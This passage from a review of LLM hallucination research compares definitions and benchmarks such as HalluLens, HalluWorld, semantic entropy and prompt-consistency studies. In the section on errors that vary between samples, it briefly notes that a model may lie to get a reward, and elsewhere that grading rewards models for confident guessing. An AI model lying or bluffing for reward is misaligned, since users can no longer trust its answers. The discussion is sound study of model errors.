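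Cao and colleagues also built a detector. For each detail in a summary, it measures how likely a language model is to fill in that detail, first given only the rest of the summary and then given the article as well. Adding the article should make a supported detail much more likely but have little effect on the likelihood of a false one. The detector also checks whether the detail appears in the article, then gives it the most common label among the 20 closest labelled examples.

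When there is an article to compare with, it is easier to check whether a detail is supported than whether it is true. Just looking for the detail in the article was right about support 92.9% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the full detector. In telling true details from false ones, the same check was right 81.3% of the time and the full detector 91.0%.

BART had apparently learned many of the true additions from other BBC articles during training. Cao and colleagues compared a model trained on BBC summaries with one trained on summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, and found that many of the true additions were likely according to the first model but not the second. "Jean-Claude" therefore probably had some support in BART's training text, even if it had none in the article that BART was summarising.

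### Support in the training text

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, keep the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" from summarisation but change the sources used to define them. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic one is inconsistent with the input.

They illustrate this with the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer. But the answer agrees with the model's training data, so it isn't a hallucination. In another example, a user asks where the 2024 Games took place according to a document that places them on Mars. The answer "Paris" is true, but it contradicts the document, so it is a hallucination.

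Bang and colleagues give two main reasons for separating hallucination from factuality. First, judging truth requires an outside authority, which people may dispute, whereas hallucination is judged against the model's own material. Second, the remedies differ. Abstaining when unsure reduces a model's unsupported claims without adding to its knowledge, while giving it documents to consult does add knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) later adopted both the distinction and the benchmark.

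HalluLens has three new tasks for extrinsic hallucination:

- PreciseWikiQA asks 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A program writes new questions from Wikipedia pages for each test, so that models can't have memorised them.
- LongWiki asks for 250 longer answers. A program splits each answer into claims and looks for support in Wikipedia.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica" or a Hong Kong bookshop called "Storyhouse". The model fails if it describes them as real.

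These are the results for four of the 13 models:

| Model | Short questions declined | Wrong among short answers attempted | Claims supported in long answers | Nonexistent things accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 71% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 27% | 57% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 57% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 81% | 39% | 86% |

GPT-4o answered more short questions correctly than any other model (53%) and had the best-supported long answers, but it accepted far more nonexistent things as real than Llama-3.1-405B did. But Llama also declined to answer over half of the questions that its training should have prepared it for.

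The definition is more distinctive than the measurements. For PreciseWikiQA, Bang and colleagues assume that each model's training data includes Wikipedia, without checking the data itself. They take a reference answer from a Wikipedia page and count both incorrect and unverifiable answers as hallucinations, so the hallucination rate is the error rate among attempts. They also found that models rank similarly on PreciseWikiQA and SimpleQA, which they classify as a test of factuality. In practice, the definition mainly affects which questions are fair to ask, because it rules out those whose answers changed after training.

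The definition also says that a claim is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A wrong answer learned from an unreliable website should therefore not count as a hallucination, but PreciseWikiQA would count it as one. NonExistentRefusal avoids this problem because no training text should describe an invented bookshop. However, a description of such a shop is false as well as unsupported, so the task can't separate the two views. LongWiki can, because a true claim counts against the model if the program finds no support for it in Wikipedia, although some other training text may support the claim.

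### Hallucination relative to a reference world

Liu and colleagues want to keep the word "hallucination", which other commentators think has become worthless, and want everyone who uses it to name their source of truth. Their formula counts an output as a hallucination if at least one of its observable claims is false, given a reference world $W$ and a conflict policy $P$. Each claim can be true, false or unknown.

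In the full definition, the reference world is $W = (S, H, R)$, where $S$ is a set of possible states of the world, $H$ is a set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier messages, and $R$ is a set of rules about which combinations can occur. A view function $V(W, x)$ selects the part of $W$ available to the model for the input $x$. That part is the whole article in summarisation and is empty in closed-book question answering.

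In their Sherlock Holmes case, the model has read the Baker Street address but replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The reply is false, and therefore a hallucination, if $W$ is the story, but true if $W$ is the real world. If $W$ includes both, the verdict depends on $P$. The model has seen the same text and given the same reply in all three cases, so people who disagree about whether it hallucinated are disagreeing about $W$ and $P$.

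*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this definition, using worlds that a program can specify completely. Changing only a model's view of the world can change how often it hallucinates. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 6.8% when it read about simple grid-shaped rooms as a list of objects, and 13.6% when the same rooms were drawn in text characters. The chess questions test conflicts between sources. Some include a correct diagram of the board and a line of code that describes the same position with two pieces swapped. The diagram takes precedence, and the false code raised GPT-5.5's rate from 0.3% to 4.0%.

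An answer key is one possible reference world, so calling every wrong answer a hallucination amounts to choosing that world. Other choices give different verdicts on the same two names:

| Reference world | "Haruki Murakami" | "Jon Fosse" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key | False | True |
| The false document from reply E | True | False |
| Training text that ends in September 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |

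In the second row, the document says only that Murakami won, which contradicts "Jon Fosse" only if $R$ includes a rule that the prize had a single winner that year. In the third row, the training text ends before the prize was announced in October 2023, so it neither supports nor contradicts either name.

### Claims that are neither true nor false

That third row is a problem for the claim to have unified the definitions. HalluLens would count both names as hallucinations because the training text doesn't support them. But the definition by Liu and colleagues would count neither, because the names are "unknown" rather than "false".

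The same problem affects summarisation. Maynez and colleagues called the correct election year 2016 an extrinsic hallucination because the article didn't give it. If the article is the reference world, the year is unknown, so the formula doesn't count it as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues apply their formula this way. In one of their examples, a model invents a capital and a population for Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film. A retrieved document says that Freedonia has no capital, so the capital is false, but the population is only unknown. Under the formula, a model that invented only the population would not have hallucinated.

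Their summarisation example contains a possible solution, a rule that the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events". Under this rule, anything the article leaves out did not happen, so every unsupported addition is false. This restores the older classification, but it also makes it false that Juncker's first name is "Jean-Claude". Anyone who wants to tell helpful additions from harmful ones, as Cao and colleagues do, would then need a second reference world.

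Other researchers also disagree about whether unknown claims are hallucinations. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe images, generally counts them as hallucinations. It counts "This is a beach in Thailand" as one if the picture shows an ordinary tropical beach, but accepts "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Under grading instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, by contrast, a claim is not contradicted just because it is absent from the reference answer. The benchmark *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) uses both standards. It counts unsupported statements in summaries as hallucinations even if they are true, but judges answers to open questions by established knowledge.

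HalluWorld also departs from the formula. Some of its questions about records of computer sessions can't be answered from the record, so the correct reply is "cannot determine". Any definite answer counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. GPT-5.5 failed 23.1% of these questions, compared with 0.9% to 2.8% of those in the other categories.

One could defend this by saying that a definite answer implies that the record settles the matter. If the record doesn't, the implied claim is false even when the answer is right, so the formula still applies. But the same reasoning would make every definite, unsupported statement a hallucination, including lucky guesses. The definition would then be much closer to the support view than its formula suggests.

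Liu and colleagues also write that they "do not call every wrong answer a hallucination". They reserve the word for errors that come from a mistaken picture of the world, and they exclude cases in which a model knows it is unsure but has learned to sound confident. Their formula still counts a falsehood from such a model as a hallucination, because it contains nothing about what the model believes. The definition usefully forces researchers to state their source of truth, but it unifies only the views that treat a hallucination as contradicting that source.

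### Closed training data

Cao and colleagues could read the articles that BART summarised, but few people outside a leading AI company can read its models' training data and check whether a claim has support there. This is the main practical objection to defining hallucination by training data rather than by wrong answers, which are much easier to count.

HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a substitute for a model's training data. Another approach is to study models whose training data is public. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues did this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) with GPT-J, whose original training data is public and contains nothing from after 2020. They trained it further on newer Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics such as DALL-E. They trained one version in the ordinary way and another with differential privacy, which adds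 noise so that no single passage has much influence on the model. Both versions then wrote articles on the AI topics. Annotators rated the claims in a sample of these articles separately for truth and for support in the original Wikipedia article.

| Sampled articles | Truth, ordinary training | Truth, private training | Support, ordinary training | Support, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
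| Those an automatic checker rated higher | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Those it rated lower | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

In the lower-rated articles, private training halved support but barely affected truth, so measuring truth alone would not have revealed the change. The sample covered only 30 topics, and the annotators looked for support in one article, not in all of GPT-J's training data. Ramesh and colleagues mostly reserve "hallucination" for information that is both false and unsupported.

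Searching all of a model's training text is harder. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces outputs back to trillions of training tokens by looking for exact matches, so a change of wording can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how highly the true source ranked.

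Training text can also contain the words of a claim without supporting it. It could mention Murakami and the Nobel Prize together thousands of times, in articles about his chances, without ever saying that he won. It's therefore not surprising that word counts did little to predict wrong answers in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025). Zhang, Gotti and colleagues indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of public training text and counted how often the words of each question and answer occurred there. On open trivia questions, the frequency of the question's wording predicted errors with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Adding word counts to the model's token probabilities raised the accuracy of error prediction on TriviaQA by at most two percentage points.

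Better search tools would not settle what counts as support. A model can correctly multiply two numbers that never appear together in its training text, and it would be odd to call the answer a hallucination. So support must include what follows from the text, which a search for matching passages can't establish. And if any supporting passage is enough, false claims can count as supported. Ravichander and colleagues found that when models recommended software packages that don't exist, the names often appeared in public training data. Under the definition in HalluLens, many of these errors would not be hallucinations, though they would still mislead a programmer who tries to install the package. The support view is therefore most useful when the source is a document that everyone can read. For closed-book questions, the difference between supported and unsupported claims is real, but researchers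 can rarely measure it.

### Lucky guesses

A student who guesses the right answer in an exam gets the mark but doesn't know the answer. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) attributes to the philosopher Robert Nozick the view that a lucky guess is not knowledge because it has no justification. Grading against an answer key can't distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge, so it rewards both. According to *Why language models hallucinate*, this is part of the reason models learn to guess.

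Counting unsupported claims instead of wrong answers changes a hallucination rate more when it is easier to guess right. If a model guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers, about 10 guesses will be right, so there are about 3,640 wrong answers and 3,650 unsupported claims. If it guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions, there are about 50 wrong answers and 100 unsupported claims. SimpleQA is closer to the birthday example, since few of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses there were right.

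The definition in HalluLens misses some lucky guesses because it depends on whether an answer agrees with the training data, not on whether the model got it from there. Suppose the training text reports Fosse's prize, but the model hardly learned it and names Fosse in only three runs out of ten. Those three answers have support in the data, so they are not hallucinations under this definition, even though chance decided when they appeared. To count them as hallucinations, a researcher would have to test how reliably the model gives the answer, for example by asking the same question repeatedly.

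Whether lucky guesses should count as hallucinations depends on the purpose. A user who gets a right answer by luck is no worse off on that occasion. But a developer who wants to know how the model will do on the next question should treat lucky and unlucky guesses alike, because the model did the same thing in both cases.

### What the five Nobel replies become

Reply A, which gives "Haruki Murakami" without a hedge, is a hallucination unless some training text says he won. If one does, HalluLens would call the reply a factual error instead.

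Reply B, "Perhaps Haruki Murakami, but I am not sure", is harder to classify. The name has no more support than in A, but the model also says it is not sure. The graders in HalluLens treat an answer as a refusal if it abstains because of uncertainty, and B both abstains and answers. Reply C, "I don't know", makes no claim about the prize, so it can't be a hallucination. If the answer was in the training data, HalluLens counts C as a false refusal.

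Whether reply D, the lucky "Jon Fosse", is a hallucination depends on when the training data ends. If the data ends in September 2023, the reply is true but has no support, so it is a hallucination. If the data includes the announcement, the reply has support, even if the model was guessing.

Reply E is not a hallucination, because the document supplied with the question says that Murakami won. If the user had asked who won according to that document, "Jon Fosse" would have been a hallucination.

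## The view that wrong answers are of several kinds

Most people can't search a model's training data, but they can ask the model the same question many times. One model may answer the Nobel question with "Haruki Murakami" every time, while another may say Murakami, then Annie Ernaux, then Jon Fosse. If a benchmark happens to record "Haruki Murakami" for both, it gives them the same correctness label. Several groups of researchers object that a single error rate therefore mixes failures with different causes that need different remedies.

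An error that stays wrong when someone rephrases or repeats the question is persistent. One that changes, sometimes to the right answer, is unstable.

### Errors that vary between samples

Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to expect all wrong answers to share one mechanism. Semantic entropy, their measure of disagreement between samples, is meant to detect only wrong answers that are also arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, although the instructions were identical.

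Farquhar and his colleagues set aside errors that can look the same but have different causes. A model may repeat a misconception from its training text, lie to get a reward, or reason badly in a systematic way. Repeating the question doesn't reveal any of these errors. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic".

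Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a principal category of errors because semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better than a classifier trained on the model's activations, even though the classifier could in principle detect any kind of error. This inference depends on the classifier being good, and theirs read only the final activations. Orgad and colleagues later improved a similar classifier considerably on one model by moving it to the exact answer token, so a weak classifier may explain part of semantic entropy's advantage.

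The method also works on longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote questions that the claim would answer, then answered each question three more times. Claims were more likely to be false when these answers varied, and this test worked better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer.

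### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out to separate wrong answers where the model lacks the fact from those where it has the fact but still gets it wrong. The distinction matters because a model that lacks the fact needs a source to consult, or should abstain, while one that has it may need only a better prompt.

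They asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each question six times, once with greedy generation and five times with sampling. If the reference answer never appeared, they classed the error as ignorance. If it appeared all six times, they assumed the model knew the answer. They then put a new introduction before each known question and counted how often the model now got it wrong.

| Introduction | Wrong answers to known questions |
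|---|---|
| A request for factual, precise answers | 4% to 12% |
| A request for help in the voice of an invented person | 4% to 13% |
| A story about two students and a hard test, with spelling mistakes | 4% to 14% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 11% to 24% |

Even the request for factual answers produced errors. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after this request it answered "Arctic fox". The request may not be the only cause, because the prompts in the knowledge test contained three worked examples, while the prompts with this request contained one.

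To test the remedies, Simhi and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors it made from ignorance. *HACK* instead tested steering, which changes the model's activations directly and adds no information, and reports that it removed up to 22% of errors made despite knowledge and under 8% of errors from ignorance.

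Some of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted the questions. They classed an answer as unknown to the model if six attempts had failed, and as known if six had succeeded. A seventh attempt with a slightly different prompt was therefore likely to fail on the unknown answers and had a good chance of succeeding on the known ones. The results show that six trials can predict which errors a change of prompt will correct, which is useful to a developer, but they are weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms.

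Activations offer a more independent check. Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers on them to distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. Accuracy was 60% to 70% with the introduction that contained wrong answers and about 50% with the milder ones, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations therefore differ somewhat between the three kinds of answer, but not sharply.

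The study also leaves out every question that a model answered correctly between one and five times out of six. It would usually leave out the question that our model answers with Fosse in three runs out of ten.

### Certain, wrong and able to answer correctly

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that a model that knows the right answer is often certain even when it gives a wrong one. They again started with questions that a model reliably answered correctly, and they induced errors with the story about two students or with a childlike request for help with a school project. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the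 "certain" side.

These errors recurred under a different introduction more often than chance would predict, so they were not just noise in the certainty scores. With certainty measured by token probability, 27% of the TriviaQA questions that Llama got wrong with certainty under either introduction were in the sets for both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was less than 4%.

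*HACK* combines knowledge and certainty into four types:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

"Certainty" here refers to the model's probabilities, so an answer can count as "informed hedging" without any hedge in its wording. The top left type is hard to detect because neither the wording nor the probabilities give any warning of the error. The model could also have avoided this error. *HACK* reports that some remedies that work well on average do disproportionately badly on this type.

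### Stable accuracy, changing answers

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, look only at whether a model's answers stay the same, not at what the model knows. They tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. One question, from the medical benchmark Med-HALT, describes a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct gave the same wrong answer. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, the base model switched between answers, while the instruct model kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who repeated the question might therefore notice that something was wrong with the base model's answer, but would only become more confident in the instruct model's.

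Let $G(p^i(x_k))$ be the option that model $G$ picks for question $x_k$ under prompt version $p^i$. A benchmark shows prompt multiplicity if the choice differs between two versions for at least one question. The share of the $n$ questions for which this happens is the ambiguity:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{i,j}\ \mathbf{1}\big[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))\big].$$

Self-consistency applies to one question. It is the chance that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same answer:

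$$SC_k = 1 - \Pr_{i,j}\big[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))\big].$$

Suppose a model picks tetracycline under 18 of 20 orderings and amoxicillin under the other two. With two independent draws, $SC = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Ganesh and colleagues call a question "prompt-agnostic" if SC is at least 0.8, so this question just qualifies. If the split were 17 to 3, SC would be about 0.75 and the question would be "prompt-sensitive".

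These are the results for the largest model of each family, with the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt versions:

| Model | Med-HALT accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Med-HALT ambiguity | TruthfulQA ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 29.0% | 0.43 | 52% | 23% |
| Pythia-12B | 28.2% | 0.39 | 50% | 20% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 28.5% | 0.62 | 56% | 18% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 0.42 | 61% | 22% |
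| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 0.23 | 31% | 17% |
| OPT-30B | 28.3% | 0.42 | 50% | 23% |

Accuracy on Med-HALT varied by less than half a percentage point for every model here except Bloom, yet at least half of the answers changed for every model except Llama3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy can stay the same because gains and losses cancel, as when a new ordering turns 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right.

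Ambiguity is a strict measure, since one different choice in 20 orderings is enough to count an answer as ambiguous. The models are also old, and their accuracy on Med-HALT isn't far above the 20% to 25% that guessing would give, so unstable answers are to be expected. The comparison with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, is more informative. Far fewer answers changed there, even though Ganesh and colleagues tried 50 prompt versions, compared with only 20 on Med-HALT. Most of the errors were persistent. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person of the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat, although Claudette Colvin did so nine months earlier.

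Ganesh and colleagues propose replacing "factual" and "hallucinated" with three categories: consistently right, consistently wrong, and "randomness". Answers that change with the prompt count as randomness, even when they are right. Accuracy on these two benchmarks was 25% to 30%, but only 15% to 20% of answers were consistently right.

The remedy for one kind of error can create the other. When Ganesh and colleagues gave the models a search program that supplied Wikipedia passages, the models made fewer errors overall, but many consistent errors became random ones. The program often found different passages when the wording of the question changed.

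### Do detectors track consistency?

Ganesh and colleagues also claim that detectors "detect consistency, not correctness". They base this claim on an experiment with four simple scores: the perplexity of the chosen option (a measure of how improbable its text is), the entropy over all the options, a similarity between activations, and the probability of "Yes" when the model judges its own answer.

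For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores separately over the right and wrong answers, which gave 16 pairs of averages. They then used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the differences within the pairs centred on zero. They repeated this with prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive questions in place of right and wrong answers. They ran both comparisons for four detectors on three benchmarks, which made twelve tests of each kind.

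The difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was significant at the 5% level in 11 of the 12 tests, while the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in 6. The detectors separated right from wrong answers in none of the four tests on TruthfulQA, but in three of the four on each of the other two benchmarks. These results fit the description "consistency more reliably than correctness" better than "not correctness".

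The test also ignores how large a difference is. If a detector's average were higher for wrong answers by 0.001 in all 16 models, the p-value would be about 0.00003. Averaging over thousands of answers also hides how well a detector ranks individual ones, which AUROC measures. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors may have more predictive power than their test reveals, and that they left out more advanced methods. The failure on TruthfulQA is the most convincing result, because uncertainty-based scores should fail where models consistently repeat misconceptions.

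### Sorting errors by rephrasing the question

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, by Hazel Kim and colleagues, adds expressed uncertainty as a separate category. It defines a hallucination as a confident wrong answer and divides hallucinations by whether any rewording recovers the right answer.

The labelling rule starts from questions that the model fails to answer correctly under the original prompt. Kim and colleagues ask each of these again under many conditions and give it one label:

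- "Semantic illusion" if at least one reply is correct.
- "Expressed uncertainty" if no reply is correct and at least one expresses uncertainty.
- "Confabulation" if every reply is wrong and none expresses uncertainty.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's.

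The conditions combine 30 paraphrases, three or four instructions and five settings for choosing tokens. With three instructions, that makes 450 conditions per question. Kim and colleagues tested two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

A single correct reply is therefore enough to show that the knowledge is "accessible", which is a lenient standard. If a model were guessing with a 1% chance of being right each time, it would be right at least once in 450 independent attempts with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{450}$, or about 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. The shorter procedure that Kim and colleagues recommend, with about ten paraphrases and greedy generation, would reduce it to about 10%. Still, the rule can't distinguish a fact that the model struggles to retrieve from a lucky guess. Among questions labeled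 "semantic illusion", the median share of paraphrases that produced a correct answer was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Simhi and colleagues would not say that a model knows an answer it gives so rarely.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that changes from one sample to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for an error that no rewording corrects. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the word in the older sense, for answers that contradict each other across samples.

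The disagreement is about more than the word "hallucination". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum* attributes variation in a model's answers to missing knowledge, whereas Kim and colleagues treat an answer that is sometimes right as a sign that the model has the knowledge.

The two senses do overlap when a model gives a different wrong answer each time. This table applies the four divisions to a model that answers the Nobel question repeatedly, without ever hedging:

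| Answers over many attempts | Farquhar and colleagues | Simhi and colleagues (2024) | Ganesh and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Murakami | Not a confabulation | Ignorance | Consistent error | Confabulation |
| A different wrong writer each time | Confabulation | Ignorance | Randomness | Confabulation |
| Murakami 70%, Fosse 30% | Confabulation when it says Murakami | Usually left out | Randomness | Semantic illusion, if the original answer was Murakami |

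A report that a method "detects confabulations" could thus mean that it catches the model in the first row or that it misses it.

### Which errors can methods correct?

Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original prompt, not the paraphrases or the labels. The methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the unstable errors that they flagged and tried to fix, compared with 2% to 4% of the persistent ones.

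Kim and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't merely restate the definition, because the methods never saw the paraphrases. This answers only part of the objection, since the same model had already failed on the persistent errors in hundreds of attempts. A method that draws on that model again is therefore unlikely to succeed on them, whatever prompt it receives.

The results for methods that supply outside knowledge are harder to dismiss, since the model's earlier failures needn't limit them. These methods corrected about 20% of persistent errors, far more than the other methods did, but they corrected a larger share of unstable errors. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added text often doesn't contain the particular fact the model is missing. A developer could check for that before running a search on every question.

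### Testing the detector scores

The paper claims that hallucination detectors mostly respond to expressed uncertainty, which isn't hallucination. Seven uncertainty-based methods gave it their highest average score, 0.61, compared with 0.54 for persistent errors and 0.43 for unstable ones.

The standard deviations across methods are 0.20 to 0.25, much larger than the gap of 0.07 between expressed uncertainty and persistent errors. The 0.61 is also based on only 2% of the errors. That share is small because instructions such as "No explanation" restricted the model to giving only the answer, which left it little room to express doubt.

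Kim and colleagues therefore made a second set of labels with one more instruction, which invites the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain:

| | Persistent errors | Unstable errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, three instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, four instructions | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Average detector score, three instructions | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
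| Average detector score, four instructions | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by detectors, three instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed by detectors, four instructions | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The extra instruction changed the labels but not the detectors' input, which was only the original prompt and the reply to it. Each label is based on the model's replies to a question under all the conditions. A question can therefore be labeled as expressed uncertainty because the model answered "I don't know" under one condition out of hundreds, even if its original reply was "Haruki Murakami", with no hedging.

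If both sets of labels describe the same replies, more than nine in ten of the items labelled as expressed uncertainty in the second set were confident errors in the reply that the detector scored. Adding a condition can't turn an unstable error into expressed uncertainty, because a correct reply already seen still counts. So the 32% in the second set can include only the 2% from the first set and former persistent errors, which must make up at least 30 of the 32 percentage points. An error counted as persistent in the first set only if the model expressed no uncertainty under any condition, including the original prompt.

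The averages fit this explanation. When persistent errors and expressed uncertainty are combined, weighted by their shares, the detectors' average score is 0.54 in the first set and 0.55 in the second, and they miss 34% and 33% respectively. The items are nearly the same in both sets, but most of them moved from one column to another.

By the paper's own definition, most of the "expressed uncertainty" in the second set consists of hallucinations, which a detector should flag. The scores suggest that uncertainty-based methods can pick out flatly stated errors that the model would withdraw if given permission, which is more favourable to detectors than what Kim and colleagues conclude. The detectors missed half of the errors that the model repeats even with that permission. This is a real weakness, though such errors make up only 4% of the total and the methods varied widely.

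The labels also do not match the definition. Kim and colleagues say that replies such as "I am not sure but maybe" express uncertainty. Their prompt asked for a "best guess" and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. But their formal rule counts a reply as uncertain only if the score is zero or the model explicitly refuses, so a wrong answer with 5% confidence would count as confident.

A fair test would label the reply that the detector scores. Researchers could compare unhedged errors with hedged or abstaining replies to the same prompt, and use the paraphrases only to subdivide the unhedged errors.

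### Matching detectors to kinds of error

If errors differ in kind, different detectors should suit different benchmarks. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, look for this pattern using four categories of their own: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by the prompt, and unstable reasoning. In their example of distraction, they ask a model which musician recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The model picks Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars. They suggest that the words "Warner Bros. Records" bias it towards Clapton.

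Their own detector removes the word or phrase that most affects the answer and measures how the model's preference changes. Here are AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists, covering facts the model had learned, on TriviaQA, and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. SelfCheckGPT is another method based on agreement between samples.

| | Scientists | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
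| Removing key words | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Best detector based on activations | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Share of errors due to distraction | 57% | 11% | 47% |

No detector scores highest on every dataset, and on GSM8K a combination of signals reached 0.82. But these results only partly match the theory. Removing key words should work best where distraction causes most of the errors, yet its highest score is on TriviaQA, where distraction causes 11% of them. On GSM8K, two methods based on disagreement between samples score 0.79 and 0.50, so the details of a detector evidently matter as much as the kind of error it targets.

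### Do the kinds depend on the rephrasings?

Kim and colleagues accept that a persistent error may be one for which nobody has yet found the right wording. A new paraphrase can turn a persistent error into an unstable one but never the reverse, so they treat the share of persistent errors as an upper limit on what the model can't retrieve. They also found that labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

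That result shows that the labels are stable within one pool of similar paraphrases, but they may change with a different kind of prompt. Inviting "I don't know" as an answer reduced the share of persistent errors from 36% to 4% and barely changed the share of unstable errors. The distinction between "sometimes right" and "never right" therefore seems much more stable than the distinction between confident and uncertain.

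Comparing studies strengthens the objection. Kim and colleagues classed over 60% of errors on TriviaQA and SimpleQA as unstable, while Tong and colleagues attributed only 2.4% of errors on TriviaQA to unstable reasoning and 11% to distraction. Both studies included a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. However, the two studies define and measure their categories differently. Tong and colleagues also warn that their percentages aren't strictly comparable even between benchmarks, so neither study's figure can serve as the share of a model's errors that are unstable.

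Some findings hold up when the prompts or thresholds change. Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier with one prompt introduction to spot errors a model makes despite knowing the answer. When they tested it with another introduction, its accuracy fell by only about five percentage points on average at the layer they compared. Ganesh and colleagues changed their consistency threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 and to 0.9, which moved questions between categories but did not change their conclusions about detectors.

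The divisions are therefore valid as descriptions of how a model behaves under a stated set of prompts, but not as fixed kinds of error. Much of the problem comes from assigning labels to something that varies by degree. A study could instead report how often the model answers each question correctly across the prompts, which would distinguish a model that is right in 1 of 30 attempts from one that is right in 25.

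### Sorting the five Nobel replies

Reply A, "Haruki Murakami" stated without hedging, can't be classified from the text alone, because the classification depends on whether the model gives the same name when asked again. If it always does, Kim and colleagues would call the reply a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would not. If it sometimes answers "Jon Fosse" instead, Farquhar and colleagues would call the reply a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would not.

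Reply B, "Perhaps Haruki Murakami, but I am not sure", expresses uncertainty in the sense Kim and colleagues intend, but their labelling rule would miss it unless the model also gave a confidence of zero. The hedge has little effect under the other three divisions, which treat B like A.

By Kim and colleagues' account, reply C, "I don't know", should not count as a hallucination. But if the model answers "Jon Fosse" to a single rephrasing of the question, their rule labels the question a semantic illusion, which they count as a hallucination. Simhi and colleagues would class six replies of "I don't know" as ignorance, because none contains the reference answer.

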